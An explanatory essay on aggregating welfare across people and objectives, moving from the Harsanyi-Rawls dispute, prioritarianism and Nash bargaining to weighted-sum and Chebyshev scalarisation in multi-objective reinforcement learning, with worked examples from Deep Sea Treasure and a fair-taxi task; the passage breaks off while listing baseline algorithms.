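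Utility already reflects the fact that an extra dollar matters less to the rich, so a planner who takes the square root of everyone's utility for that reason counts the same fact twice. To justify a concave function of utility, she needs a different reason, such as a belief that a gain in well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

### Rawls and the original position

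In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions if they didn't know their own class, talents or interests. He calls this situation the original position and the ignorance a "veil". He thinks people in this position would put equal basic liberties first and then adopt the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged group.

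The difference principle measures advantage by primary goods, which are things such as income, wealth and opportunities that people want whatever their other aims. This makes it easier to apply, because nobody has to measure how much satisfaction people get from their income. But two people with the same income count as equally well off even if one of them spends half of it on medicine.

Suppose three possible societies each have two groups of equal size, with incomes of (20, 20), (30, 60) and (25, 120). The difference principle selects the second, so it allows inequality when the poorer group gains from it. The sum of incomes selects the third. The sum of their logarithms also selects the third, even though logarithms give diminishing returns to income. Steeper diminishing returns can remove the disagreement. If each person's utility is −1/x² for an income of x, the sum of utilities selects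 the second society.

Rawls's parties choose by maximin because each might turn out to belong to the worst-off group. He says maximin suits only situations in which people have no basis for assigning probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the alternatives. He also thinks a party who chose by maximin could more easily justify her choice to her descendants.

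Harsanyi's observer is in almost the same situation but assigns equal probabilities. Rawls agreed that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used any, but he objected to using probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using them. If someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if he loses, her choice shows whether she treats his chance of winning as at least a half or at most a half. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, a party who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person. The bet is weaker evidence than he suggests, because any single choice fits some probability, and the axioms are needed to show that all of a person's choices must fit the same one.

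Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is about moral ideals and only looks like a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality. Harsanyi's text partly supports this reading, since he says that equal probabilities can also express the purely moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight.

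### Harsanyi's counterexamples to maximin

Harsanyi's first example is a choice between a tedious job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin selects New York however small the risk. But if death scores 0, the New York job 99 and the Chicago job 100, expected utility favours Chicago when the chance of a crash is below 1%. Rawls could reply that the traveller knows the odds are tiny, whereas the parties in the original position don't know the odds.

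In another of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi claims that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. Whether it does depends on how we measure fortune. If each patient's score is their remaining years of life, treating the healthier patient gives something like (50, 0), and treating the cancer patient gives something like (0, 0.5). The minimum is 0 in both cases, so under leximin the larger scores decide, and the healthier patient gets the drug.

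Harsanyi gives a stronger example, a choice between teaching advanced mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person and giving a person with a severe learning disability some training that helps only slightly. He gives no numbers, but the gifted person and the disabled person might score 90 and 10 with the mathematics lessons, and 60 and 11 with the training. Maximin selects the training, which gains the disabled person 1 point and loses the gifted person 30. Harsanyi adds that maximin would select the training however many other people lost their education to pay for it.

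Rawls defended this kind of priority with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never only as means. He thought that passing over the worse-off person because someone else would benefit more treats her as a means. Harsanyi found this forced, because using a person as a means normally involves using her body or abilities for others, and here she only fails to receive resources she did not own. He added that if the argument worked, it would apply more strongly to denying someone a great benefit so that another person can have a trivial one.

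Rawls also replied, in 1974, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society rather than for a doctor's patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples scale up easily, since a government must decide whether scarce medical staff should give priority to the hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill. He asked at what number of people the moral principles should change. A better defence of Rawls is that the difference principle ranks groups by income and other primary goods, whereas the examples rank people by health or ability. The examples therefore count more against maximin as a general rule for welfare than against the principle Rawls proposed.

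Saving for future generations is a problem for both Harsanyi and Rawls. The economist Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that, with reasonable-looking utility functions, maximising the sum can require a society to save more than half of its income. The difference principle instead requires no net saving, because later generations will probably be richer anyway and any saving would take from the worse off. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties choosing the principles care about their descendants. Harsanyi called that assumption ad hoc and instead revised the utilities, arguing that later generations would gain less from extra wealth than Ramsey's functions imply.

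Harsanyi thought the two theories lead to much the same policies in most everyday cases, and he quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow as holding a similar view. He also accepted maximin as a useful approximation in the study of taxes, where it requires less detailed comparison of utilities.

### Leximin and priority for the worse off

To break ties, Rawls favoured a lexical version of the difference principle, which is leximin applied to social positions. This version still gives the worst off the absolute priority that Harsanyi attacked, so it ranks (60, 11) above (90, 10).

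Prioritarianism lies between leximin and the sum. A prioritarian adds up a concave function of each person's well-being, so a gain counts for more when the person is worse off, but a large enough gain to someone better off can outweigh it. If the function is the square root, (90, 10) scores 12.6 and (60, 11) scores 11.1, so the prioritarian pays for the mathematics lessons. The number of people who gain also matters. Raising one person from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 104 adds about 0.198, so raising eleven people from 100 to 104 outweighs raising one from 0 to 4. Leximin would help the person at 0 however many others would miss out on a gain.

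The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's theorem on the basis that it leaves room for prioritarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that economists first acclaimed the theorem as pathbreaking and that Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences among lotteries, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of her well-being. Well-being levels of (5, 5) then give a total utility of 4.5, and (10, 0) only 3.2, even though total well-being is the same. Maximising the sum of utilities, as the theorem requires, is then prioritarian because it gives more weight to the well-being of the worse off.

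The theorem does connect how society compares people with how each person judges her own gambles. If society uses the square root to compare people, each person must use it for her own gambles too, so she prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write that a defender of utilitarianism can complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that one prospect is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. They call this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis and report the philosopher John Broome's view that it is implausible at first sight. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that staking all one's well-being on an even chance of doubling it or losing it is as good as keeping it.

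Some prioritarians accept that hypothesis for individuals and use a concave function only for society, so they must sometimes override unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone can have a well-being of 4 for certain, or a single coin toss can give everyone 9 or everyone 0. The toss gives each person an expected well-being of 4.5, so it is better for everybody. If the concave function is the square root, society's expected score per person is 1.5 with the toss and 2 without it, so these prioritarians must reject the toss. Several writers accept this result and give up the Pareto principle for risky prospects while keeping it for certain outcomes.

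### Nash's bargaining axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a deal. Each has a utility function that satisfies axioms like Harsanyi's. Nash sets both utilities to zero at the outcome without an agreement, which leaves the unit of each scale arbitrary. The bargainers can also agree on lotteries, so the set of possible gains is convex. He then makes three assumptions about the solution:

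- Efficiency: no other possible deal is better for both.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the solution for a large set of deals also belongs to a smaller set inside it, it is the solution for the smaller set too.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two people's gains leaves the set of deals unchanged, both get the same gain.

The only rule that satisfies these assumptions picks the deal with the largest product of gains. To prove this, Nash chooses the units so that this deal becomes (1, 1). All possible deals then lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If one lay above it, a small step from (1, 1) towards that deal would raise the product above 1, and convexity makes that step possible. Nash encloses the deals in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on this line. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for the square is (1, 1). Since (1, 1) belongs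 to the original set, independence makes it the solution there as well.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap objects but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility gain is 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack's is 9 − 4 = 5, so the product is 60 and the sum is 17. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4. The sum rises to its maximum of 18, but the product falls to 56. If Bill gives up only the book for the same three objects, the sum is also 18, but Jack gains nothing.

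Now multiply Jack's utilities by 20. The products become

12 × (20 × 5) = 20 × 60 = 1,200
14 × (20 × 4) = 20 × 56 = 1,120

Both products grow by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Maximizing the sum, however, now gives Jack all nine objects and leaves Bill with a loss of 12.

The zero point does affect the choice. If Ann and Bob divide €100, each has utility proportional to their share, and both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is largest at €50 each. If Ann would get €40 without a deal, the rule maximises (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is her share, and she gets €70. The rule therefore favours a person with a better fallback. It also favours the person whose utility rises more steadily with money. If both fallbacks are zero and Bob's utility is the square root of his share while Ann's is proportional to hers, Ann gets two thirds. The rule may predict what bargainers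 would agree to, but it gives only a weak reason to call the division just, especially if Bob's utility has that shape because he is poor.

The independence assumption can also be disputed. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of utility, and then a new rule prevents Bob from getting more than 5. Nash's solution stays at (5, 5), even though Bob's best possible result has halved. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derive a different unique solution from another set of four axioms. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain, which here is two thirds, or (6.7, 3.3). For two people, this is maximin after dividing each person's gain by its maximum.

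### What each rule has to measure

Harsanyi distinguishes between comparing levels of utility, such as whether Ann is worse off than Bob, and comparing gains, such as whether Ann would benefit more than Bob from a concert. Adding up utilities requires comparing people's gains but doesn't require a common zero point, while maximin requires only comparing their levels.

| Rule | What it needs for each person | What it needs between people |
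|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Sizes of gains | Comparable gains |
| Maximin and leximin | A ranking of outcomes | Comparable levels |
| Sum of a concave function of well-being | Sizes of gains and usually a zero | Comparable levels and gains |
| Nash's product of gains | Sizes of gains and the outcome without a deal | Nothing |
| Difference principle | An index of primary goods | The same index for everyone |

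Comparisons of people's levels of well-being can determine how their gains compare. Suppose Ann in situation A is as well off as Bob in B, and Ann in A′ is as well off as Bob in B′. Then Ann's gain from A to A′ equals Bob's gain from B to B′. If the sizes of each person's gains are also meaningful, this one match fixes the ratio between their units of utility. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who accepts measurable gains and comparable levels must also accept comparable gains. Someone who thinks that utilities only rank outcomes can still compare levels and use leximin, but cannot use the sum.

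## A treasure-hunting task where no weights select the middle options

Even when everyone agrees on how to compare the objectives, a weighted sum can exclude some Pareto-optimal options. Suppose the objective vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The third option is Pareto-optimal because each of the others is worse on one objective. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the three options score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the first two options beats the third. Maximin and Nash welfare both rank the third option first because it scores 0.45 on both objectives, while each of the others scores 0 on one.

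Bazgan and colleagues call an option supported if it has the highest total for some set of positive weights. An unsupported option is Pareto-optimal but doesn't have the highest total for any positive weights. If the third option were (0.55, 0.55), it would be supported, because its total would be highest whenever w is between 0.45 and 0.55.

### The convex hull

The average of two options can never have a higher weighted sum than both of them. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives. So for any weights, at least one of the two extreme options has a higher weighted sum than (0.45, 0.45).

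The convex hull of a set of options is the set of all their weighted averages. On a graph with one objective on each axis, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If there are finitely many options, a Pareto-optimal option is supported exactly when no point in the hull is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The weights that give a supported option the highest total are its supporting weights. They determine the slope of a line that touches the hull at that option, with the rest of the hull on or below it.

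Weighted sums can reach every part of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, which means, when the objectives are maximised, that it has no inward dents. The classic statement of this limit is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). Trying more weights doesn't help to reach the options in a dent. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that needs a short path past two obstacles but should also stay far from them. The weighted sum finds only a small subset of the Pareto-optimal paths, and no weights produce a more intermediate trade-off.

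A supported option may still be a good substitute for an unsupported one if the objectives are positive quantities to minimize. Suppose an option has values a and b on two objectives, and the weights are 1/a and 1/b. Its weighted total is 2, so the option with the lowest total has a value of at most 2a on the first objective and at most 2b on the second. With n objectives, the same argument gives a factor of n, and Bazgan and colleagues prove that supported options cannot guarantee a better factor in general.

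The argument fails for benefits because, although the option with the highest total scores at least 2, all of that can come from one objective while the other gets almost nothing. Bazgan and colleagues show that supported options generally can't guarantee a reasonable approximation on more than one objective at a time.

### Ten treasures at different depths

Vamplew and colleagues designed a task called Deep Sea Treasure to test learning algorithms that have two objectives. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes a submarine that starts in the top-left corner of a 10-by-11 grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Each step takes 1 unit of time, and the dive ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. More valuable treasures are further away.

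The table lists the usual ten treasures. The rescaled scores run from 0 for the worst of the ten to 1 for the best.

| Treasure | Steps | Rescaled treasure score | Rescaled time score | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
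| 24 | 13 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 74 | 17 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 124 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All ten are Pareto-optimal, because every increase in treasure takes more steps. With a weight of w on treasure and 1 − w on time, the weighted sum is

w × treasure − (1 − w) × steps

The nearest treasure scores 2w − 1 and the deepest scores 143w − 19. These are equal at w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The nearest treasure has the highest score below that weight and the deepest has the highest above it, so no weight selects any of the other eight.

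The treasure of 50 is far from winning. Going from the nearest treasure to the deepest adds 123 units for 18 extra steps, or about 6.83 units per step. At that rate, the treasure of 50, which is 14 steps away, would have to be worth 1 + 13 × 6.83, or about 89.8, to tie with the two extremes.

Maximin on the rescaled scores selects the treasure of 50, whose lower score of 0.28 is the highest in the last column. Nash welfare selects it too. Rules closer to the average don't always select it, because the front has such a deep dent. The p-mean does so only when p is below about 0.64, and generalised Gini welfare only when the weight on the lower score is above about 0.68.

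The maximin choice also depends on the scale. Cassimon and colleagues report that the original task ended after 1,000 steps. If a time score of 0 meant 1,000 steps instead of 19, every treasure would have a time score above 0.98, and maximin would select the deepest one.

Ignoring the middle treasures is correct if every step is equally bad. If each step is as bad for a captain as losing 5 units of treasure, the deepest treasure leaves her with 124 − 95 = 29, the nearest with −4, and the treasure of 50 with −20. The treasure of 50 is a reasonable choice only if how bad a step is depends on how many steps the submarine has already taken, for instance because the crew is running out of air.

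The result also depends on the treasure values. Cassimon and colleagues note that these differ between publications, and that Mossalam and colleagues chose values that make the problem convex. Cassimon and colleagues also argue that the original task is quite basic and does not always represent practical problems. Deep Sea Treasure therefore shows how badly a weighted sum can cover a front, but not how often this happens in practice.

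### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation can select any of the ten treasures. It compares each score vᵢ with a reference value zᵢ that is at least as good as the best available score on that objective. It then chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise the largest of w₁(z₁ − v₁), w₂(z₂ − v₂), …, wₙ(zₙ − vₙ)

If the reference point is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, minimizing the largest weighted shortfall is the same as maximin on the rescaled scores, because the lowest score has the largest shortfall. Other weights select other treasures. For example, weights of 0.34 on treasure and 0.66 on time select the treasure of 16. It falls short by 0.88 on treasure and 0.44 on time, so its larger weighted shortfall is about 0.30, while every other treasure has one of at least 0.32.

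The same method works for any Pareto-optimal option if the reference point is strictly better than every available score. The designer makes each weight inversely proportional to the option's shortfall on that objective, so that all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Another option could then beat it only with a smaller shortfall on every objective, which is impossible because the first option is Pareto-optimal.

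When options tie, the rule can select one that is not Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.6) have the same largest shortfall, although the first is better. Wilde and colleagues call their cost-based version of the rule a "weighted maximum". They break ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the costs.

The best route under this rule is also harder to find on a road map, because the objective with the largest weighted cost isn't known until the route is complete. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They provide an exact search that was practical in their simulations and a faster version that may miss the best route. For robots that plan continuous movements instead of following a graph, they say the weighted maximum need not be fundamentally harder than the weighted sum.

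### What learning algorithms found

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested both rules with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each move from each position. Their agents kept a separate estimate for each objective and chose moves by either a weighted sum or Chebyshev scalarisation. For Deep Sea Treasure, they trained agents under each rule with 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten trials.

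They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights. For each move, it keeps a set of possible reward vectors and discards those that are worse than another on at least one objective and better on none. It learns many policies in one run but needs a lot of memory.

A second task, Four-Room, has three objectives. The agent collects red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for this task. The hypervolume in the table is the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions match or beat, measured from a fixed poor outcome.

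| Method | Treasures found | Hypervolume, treasure task | Four-Room solutions | Hypervolume, Four-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 | 12 | 71.4 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 | 9 | 49 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 | not tested | not tested |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and deepest treasures, as expected from the geometry. Chebyshev scalarisation found these two and one more, usually the treasure worth 3 but in some runs the one worth 2 or 74. This difference has little effect on the hypervolume. The weighted sum's two treasures cover 97% of the true front's hypervolume of 801.8, because the reference point is so poor that the deepest treasure alone covers most of the region.

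Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure of 24, which may not be a real failure. Shah and Jeewa used a discount factor of 0.9, so later rewards counted for less. With the usual treasure values, which match the points they report, the treasure of 24 is worth 6.78 at the start of the dive. The treasure of 16 is worth 6.89 and takes four fewer steps, so the treasure of 24 is not Pareto-optimal at that discount.

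In Four-Room, Chebyshev scalarisation did worse than the weighted sum. Its solutions were fewer and covered a smaller hypervolume, although they were more spread out. Shah and Jeewa report 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev in their table, but 14 and 11 in their text. They trained with 64 combinations of weights for each rule, so most of the training led to duplicates or to no solution. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of positions and moves.

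Chebyshev scalarisation can in principle reach every Pareto-optimal option, but it did poorly here, partly because only 11 pairs of weights were used. If the submarine could plan its whole dive in advance, using the undiscounted rescaled scores in the treasure table, those weights would reach at least seven of the ten treasures but miss the ones worth 5 and 24.

Choosing one move at a time is probably another cause. Suppose an agent applies maximin to the rescaled scores at every step, but counts only the steps still to come. At the start, it heads for the treasure of 50. After six steps, the treasure of 74 is only 11 steps away and looks better, so the agent changes course. After 11 steps, the deepest treasure, worth 124, is only 8 steps away, and the agent changes course again. It reaches that treasure after 19 steps in total, an option it rejected at the start. To avoid this problem, a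 maximin agent has to remember the steps it has already taken. An agent using a weighted sum doesn't, because those steps lower the total of every remaining option by the same amount.

Weighted sums can also miss options that they could reach with better training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that learn from estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action is. If an action is better than expected by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other, the equal-weight sum is 0 and the agent learns nothing from it. In the paper's experiments, adding up the objectives this early could shrink the learning signal by 60–65%.

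They therefore keep the objectives separate while limiting the size of each update, and only then apply the weights. They also train the agent to behave differently when the weights change. Their single network found broader and better fronts than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, although it still used weighted sums. A gap in a learned front is therefore weak evidence of unsupported options unless the researchers know the true front, as they do in Deep Sea Treasure.

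### Choosing between policies at random

A defender of the weighted sum can answer that the middle treasures are attractive only because the submarine has to follow a fixed plan. Suppose it could choose at random, going for the deepest treasure with probability 13/18 and the nearest one otherwise. On average, it would take 1 + 18 × 13/18 = 14 steps and collect 1 + 123 × 13/18, or about 89.8. That is far more than the treasure of 50, which also takes 14 steps to reach. If only averages matter, none of the eight middle treasures is still Pareto-optimal.

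Tossing a fair coin between the nearest and deepest treasures is then also a better choice under maximin, since both expected rescaled scores are 0.5. On average, the submarine collects 62.5 in 10 steps, which beats 50 in 14 steps on both objectives.

More generally, if two policies have expected objective vectors a and b, choosing the first with probability q and the second otherwise gives qa + (1 − q)b. The set of expected outcomes is therefore convex, so its Pareto front never curves inward.

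If the set of achievable outcomes is convex, every Pareto-optimal point in it maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The vectors that are better than that point on every objective form a second convex set, which doesn't overlap with the achievable set. A straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two objectives, can separate the two sets, and its slope gives the weights. Some of these weights may be zero, but if the achievable set consists of mixtures of finitely many policies, they can always be chosen to be all positive.

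This also covers the best policy under any increasing concave welfare function applied to the expected scores. If the function is smooth, the supporting weights are its slopes at the best point, which measure how fast welfare rises with each score. If another achievable vector had a higher total under these weights, a small step towards it would raise welfare. That step would be achievable because the set is convex, so the original point could not have been the best. In the four-link network, the slopes of the sum of logarithms at the proportionally fair split are 1/0.2 = 5 for the long connection and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each short one. Their ratio is 4, the weight at which every split tied.

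So when randomising is allowed and only averages matter, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point that these welfare functions can. Either condition can fail. If the submarine has air for only 14 steps, it can always reach the treasure of 50, but the mixture that averages 14 steps runs out of air on 72% of its dives. The designer can then simply maximise treasure subject to a limit of 14 steps. Whether a coin toss between two unfair outcomes is fair is a separate question.

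A learning system may also be unable to represent the mixture. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't generally average the results of their decisions. Bian, Wang and colleagues warn in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the set of policies the system can represent is not convex, which they say is typical. They train decision rules, such as rules for car insurance, that balance revenue against equal treatment and equal outcomes across groups, and they use a version of Chebyshev scalarisation to find the trade-offs.

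Even when mixtures are available, the designer has to know the supporting weights, which depend on the solution. The weight of 18/141 in Deep Sea Treasure comes from the values and distances of the nearest and deepest treasures, which are unknown before the submarine explores. If the deepest treasure were worth 150 instead of 124, the weight would be 18/167, or about 0.108. An algorithm can instead update the weights from the slopes of a welfare function as it learns, but it then no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum.

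Knowing the weights may still not be enough to get the policy one wants. At w = 18/141, the nearest treasure, the deepest treasure and every mixture of the two have the same total, so an algorithm that maximises the sum can return any of them, including a policy that always takes the nearest treasure. At any other weight, one of the two extremes has the highest total, so no weight makes a fair coin toss between them the only best policy.

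Such ties are rare among all possible weights. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the best options have the same objective vector. With two objectives, at most countably many weight ratios are exceptions. But points in the middle of a straight stretch of the front are optimal only at one of these exceptions, so a designer who wants such a point always faces a tie.

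A front that curves outwards doesn't have this problem. If the achievable scores form a quarter circle of radius 1, equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 select (0.83, 0.55). Each point between the ends is the single best point for some choice of weights, and a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the outcome.

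## A taxi that must serve every route

The submarine's dive ends with a single treasure, but an agent that keeps working can serve one user now and another later. Fan and colleagues study this with a simulated taxi that drives on a grid. Each route has its own origin, destination and endless supply of passengers, and the taxi carries one passenger at a time. A correct delivery adds 30 points to that route's score and nothing to the others. Driving doesn't change any score, and trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place subtracts 10 points from every score.

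The taxi learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it observes its state, which consists of its position, whether it has a passenger and where that passenger is going. It then chooses one of six actions: drive north, south, east or west, pick up, or drop off. With a single reward, it could use Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a now and acts well afterwards. When the action leads to a reward r and a new state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

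Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest estimate in the new state, γ is the discount factor and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 10, the reward plus the discounted estimate for a* is 14, and η is 0.1, the old estimate rises to 10.4. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it turns out better.

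Q-learning relies on the fact that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This remains true for a weighted sum of several rewards, but not for Nash welfare.

### Fair in every run or fair on average

A designer can average the totals over many runs and apply Nash welfare to those averages (the welfare of the expected totals), or score each run with Nash welfare and average the scores (the expected welfare). In Fan and colleagues' earlier example, a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a higher welfare of expected totals than a sure outcome of slightly less than 0.5 each, but a lower expected welfare.

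For any concave welfare function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected totals (Jensen's inequality). Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to treat a policy as fair if it is unfair in every run.

This choice can go against everyone's expected interests. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) compare a sure (5, 5) with equal chances of (0, 11) and (11, 0). The gamble gives each user an expected total of 5.5, but its expected Nash welfare is 0, so the sure outcome ranks higher. From a related example, they conclude that Nash welfare is no longer guaranteed to select a Pareto-optimal policy when applied to each run separately. They still recommend applying it this way for tasks such as delivering scarce supplies, where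 each type of household should get its share every time. Some prioritarians likewise reject a gamble that is better for everybody in expectation.

The two criteria usually differ less when a run includes more independent decisions. If a taxi tosses a coin to choose between two routes before each of 100 deliveries, the split is rarely more uneven than 60–40. A 60–40 split has a Nash welfare of √(60 × 40), or about 49, compared with 50 for an equal split. The choice of criterion matters most when a run is short or when one early decision determines the rest.

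### Why the agent needs a memory

Fan and colleagues also construct a task with n users in which memory makes a large difference. First, a randomly chosen user receives 1. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user was chosen, and it picks one of n actions, each of which leaves out a different user and gives 1 to all the others. Every user receives something only if the agent leaves out the one who has already received 1.

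An agent without memory can't tell who that user is. It leaves out the right user with probability 1/n, whatever probabilities it assigns to the actions. If it leaves out the wrong user, somebody finishes with 0, which makes the Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users. An agent that remembers the first step always leaves out the right user and gets a Nash welfare of 1.

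Memory would not help here if only each user's expected total mattered. An agent that picks one of the n actions at random gives each user an expected 1/n at the first step and (n − 1)/n at the second. Each user's expected total is therefore 1, and so is the Nash welfare of these expected totals.

### Welfare Q-Learning step by step

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a vector for each state and action instead of a single number. The vector has one entry per user and estimates the rewards that user will still receive. The agent also keeps a running total of the rewards each user has received so far in the run. Each step then works as follows:

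1. The agent adds the running total to the estimated future rewards of each available action, discounted to the start of the run. It takes the action for which this sum has the highest welfare, apart from an occasional random action.
2. It observes the reward vector and the new state.
3. In the new state, it finds the action whose estimated future rewards have the highest welfare on their own. It moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted vector for that action.
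4. It adds the reward to the running total.

Suppose the taxi has earned 60 on the first route and 0 on the second, with no discounting. Its expected future rewards are (50, 20) if it heads for the first route and (20, 40) if it heads for the second. If only future rewards count, the first option has the higher Nash welfare, since 50 × 20 = 1,000 and 20 × 40 = 800. Adding the past rewards gives (110, 20) and (80, 40), with products of 2,200 and 3,200, so the taxi heads for the second route.

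The running total affects the agent's choice of action but not its estimates. The update in step 3 assumes that the agent will ignore past rewards from then on. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, and they do not guarantee that its policy is optimal.

This can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that the past rewards are (0, 10) and the agent has two actions. The first ends the run with a further reward of (4, 0). The second leads to a state where the agent can choose between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The algorithm records (1, 1) for that state, because (10, 0) has a Nash welfare of 0 on its own. It therefore calculates a Nash welfare of √(4 × 10), or 6.3, for the first action and √(1 × 11), or 3.3, for the second, and ends the run. The second action would have allowed it to finish with (10, 10), which has a Nash welfare of 10.

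Random outcomes cause another problem, because the table stores average future rewards. If an action is equally likely to lead to (1, 0) or (0, 1), its estimate approaches (0.5, 0.5). The algorithm then chooses it over a sure outcome of slightly less than 0.5 each, even though the gamble's expected Nash welfare is 0.

Fan and colleagues say they prove that the estimates converge for any welfare function, but a step in the proof fails when two actions nearly tie. The proof requires that an update never enlarges a small change in the estimates. Two actions with estimates of (4, 1) and (1, 4) have equal Nash welfare, so a tiny change can switch the agent from one to the other. Both entries of the vector it uses in the update then change by about 3.

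### Why the problem is hard

Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is APX-hard, even when nothing in the environment is random. This means that no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy whose Nash welfare is arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard. In that problem, m indivisible items must go to n people, and each person's utility is the sum of the values they place on the items they receive. To turn this into a task for an agent, the proof treats each item as a state, and the agent visits the states in a fixed order. In each state the agent chooses a person, whose score rises by the value that person places on the item. The final scores are the people's utilities, so every policy corresponds to an allocation with the same Nash welfare.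 A fast method for finding nearly optimal policies would therefore also find nearly optimal allocations, and Euiwoong Lee had already proved that no fast method can do that unless P equals NP.

The problem becomes much easier if only expected totals matter. Tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets an item then counts the same as giving each of them half. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan, 2022) treats the share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action as the unknowns. The average reward on each objective is a weighted sum of these shares, and the rules of the environment are linear constraints on them. Maximising a concave welfare function is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. With maximin, it becomes a linear programme.

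The best policy under this approach may be random. Agarwal and colleagues describe a scheduler with only one state that must share a resource between two users. A policy without memory or randomness always gives the resource to the same user, so a fair scheduler without memory has to randomise.

They also give a version for neural networks. It computes how each objective's expected total would change with the network's parameters, then weights each change by the welfare function's current slope for that objective. Under Nash welfare, an objective with a tenth of another's total gets ten times the weight. Each update therefore still uses a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights shift towards whichever objective is behind.

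### The taxi and resource-gathering experiments

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning with Nash welfare in two simulated environments. Each episode lasted 10,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the algorithm with three others:

- Weighted sum: Q-learning with fixed weights. They tried many combinations of weights and kept the one with the highest Nash welfare.
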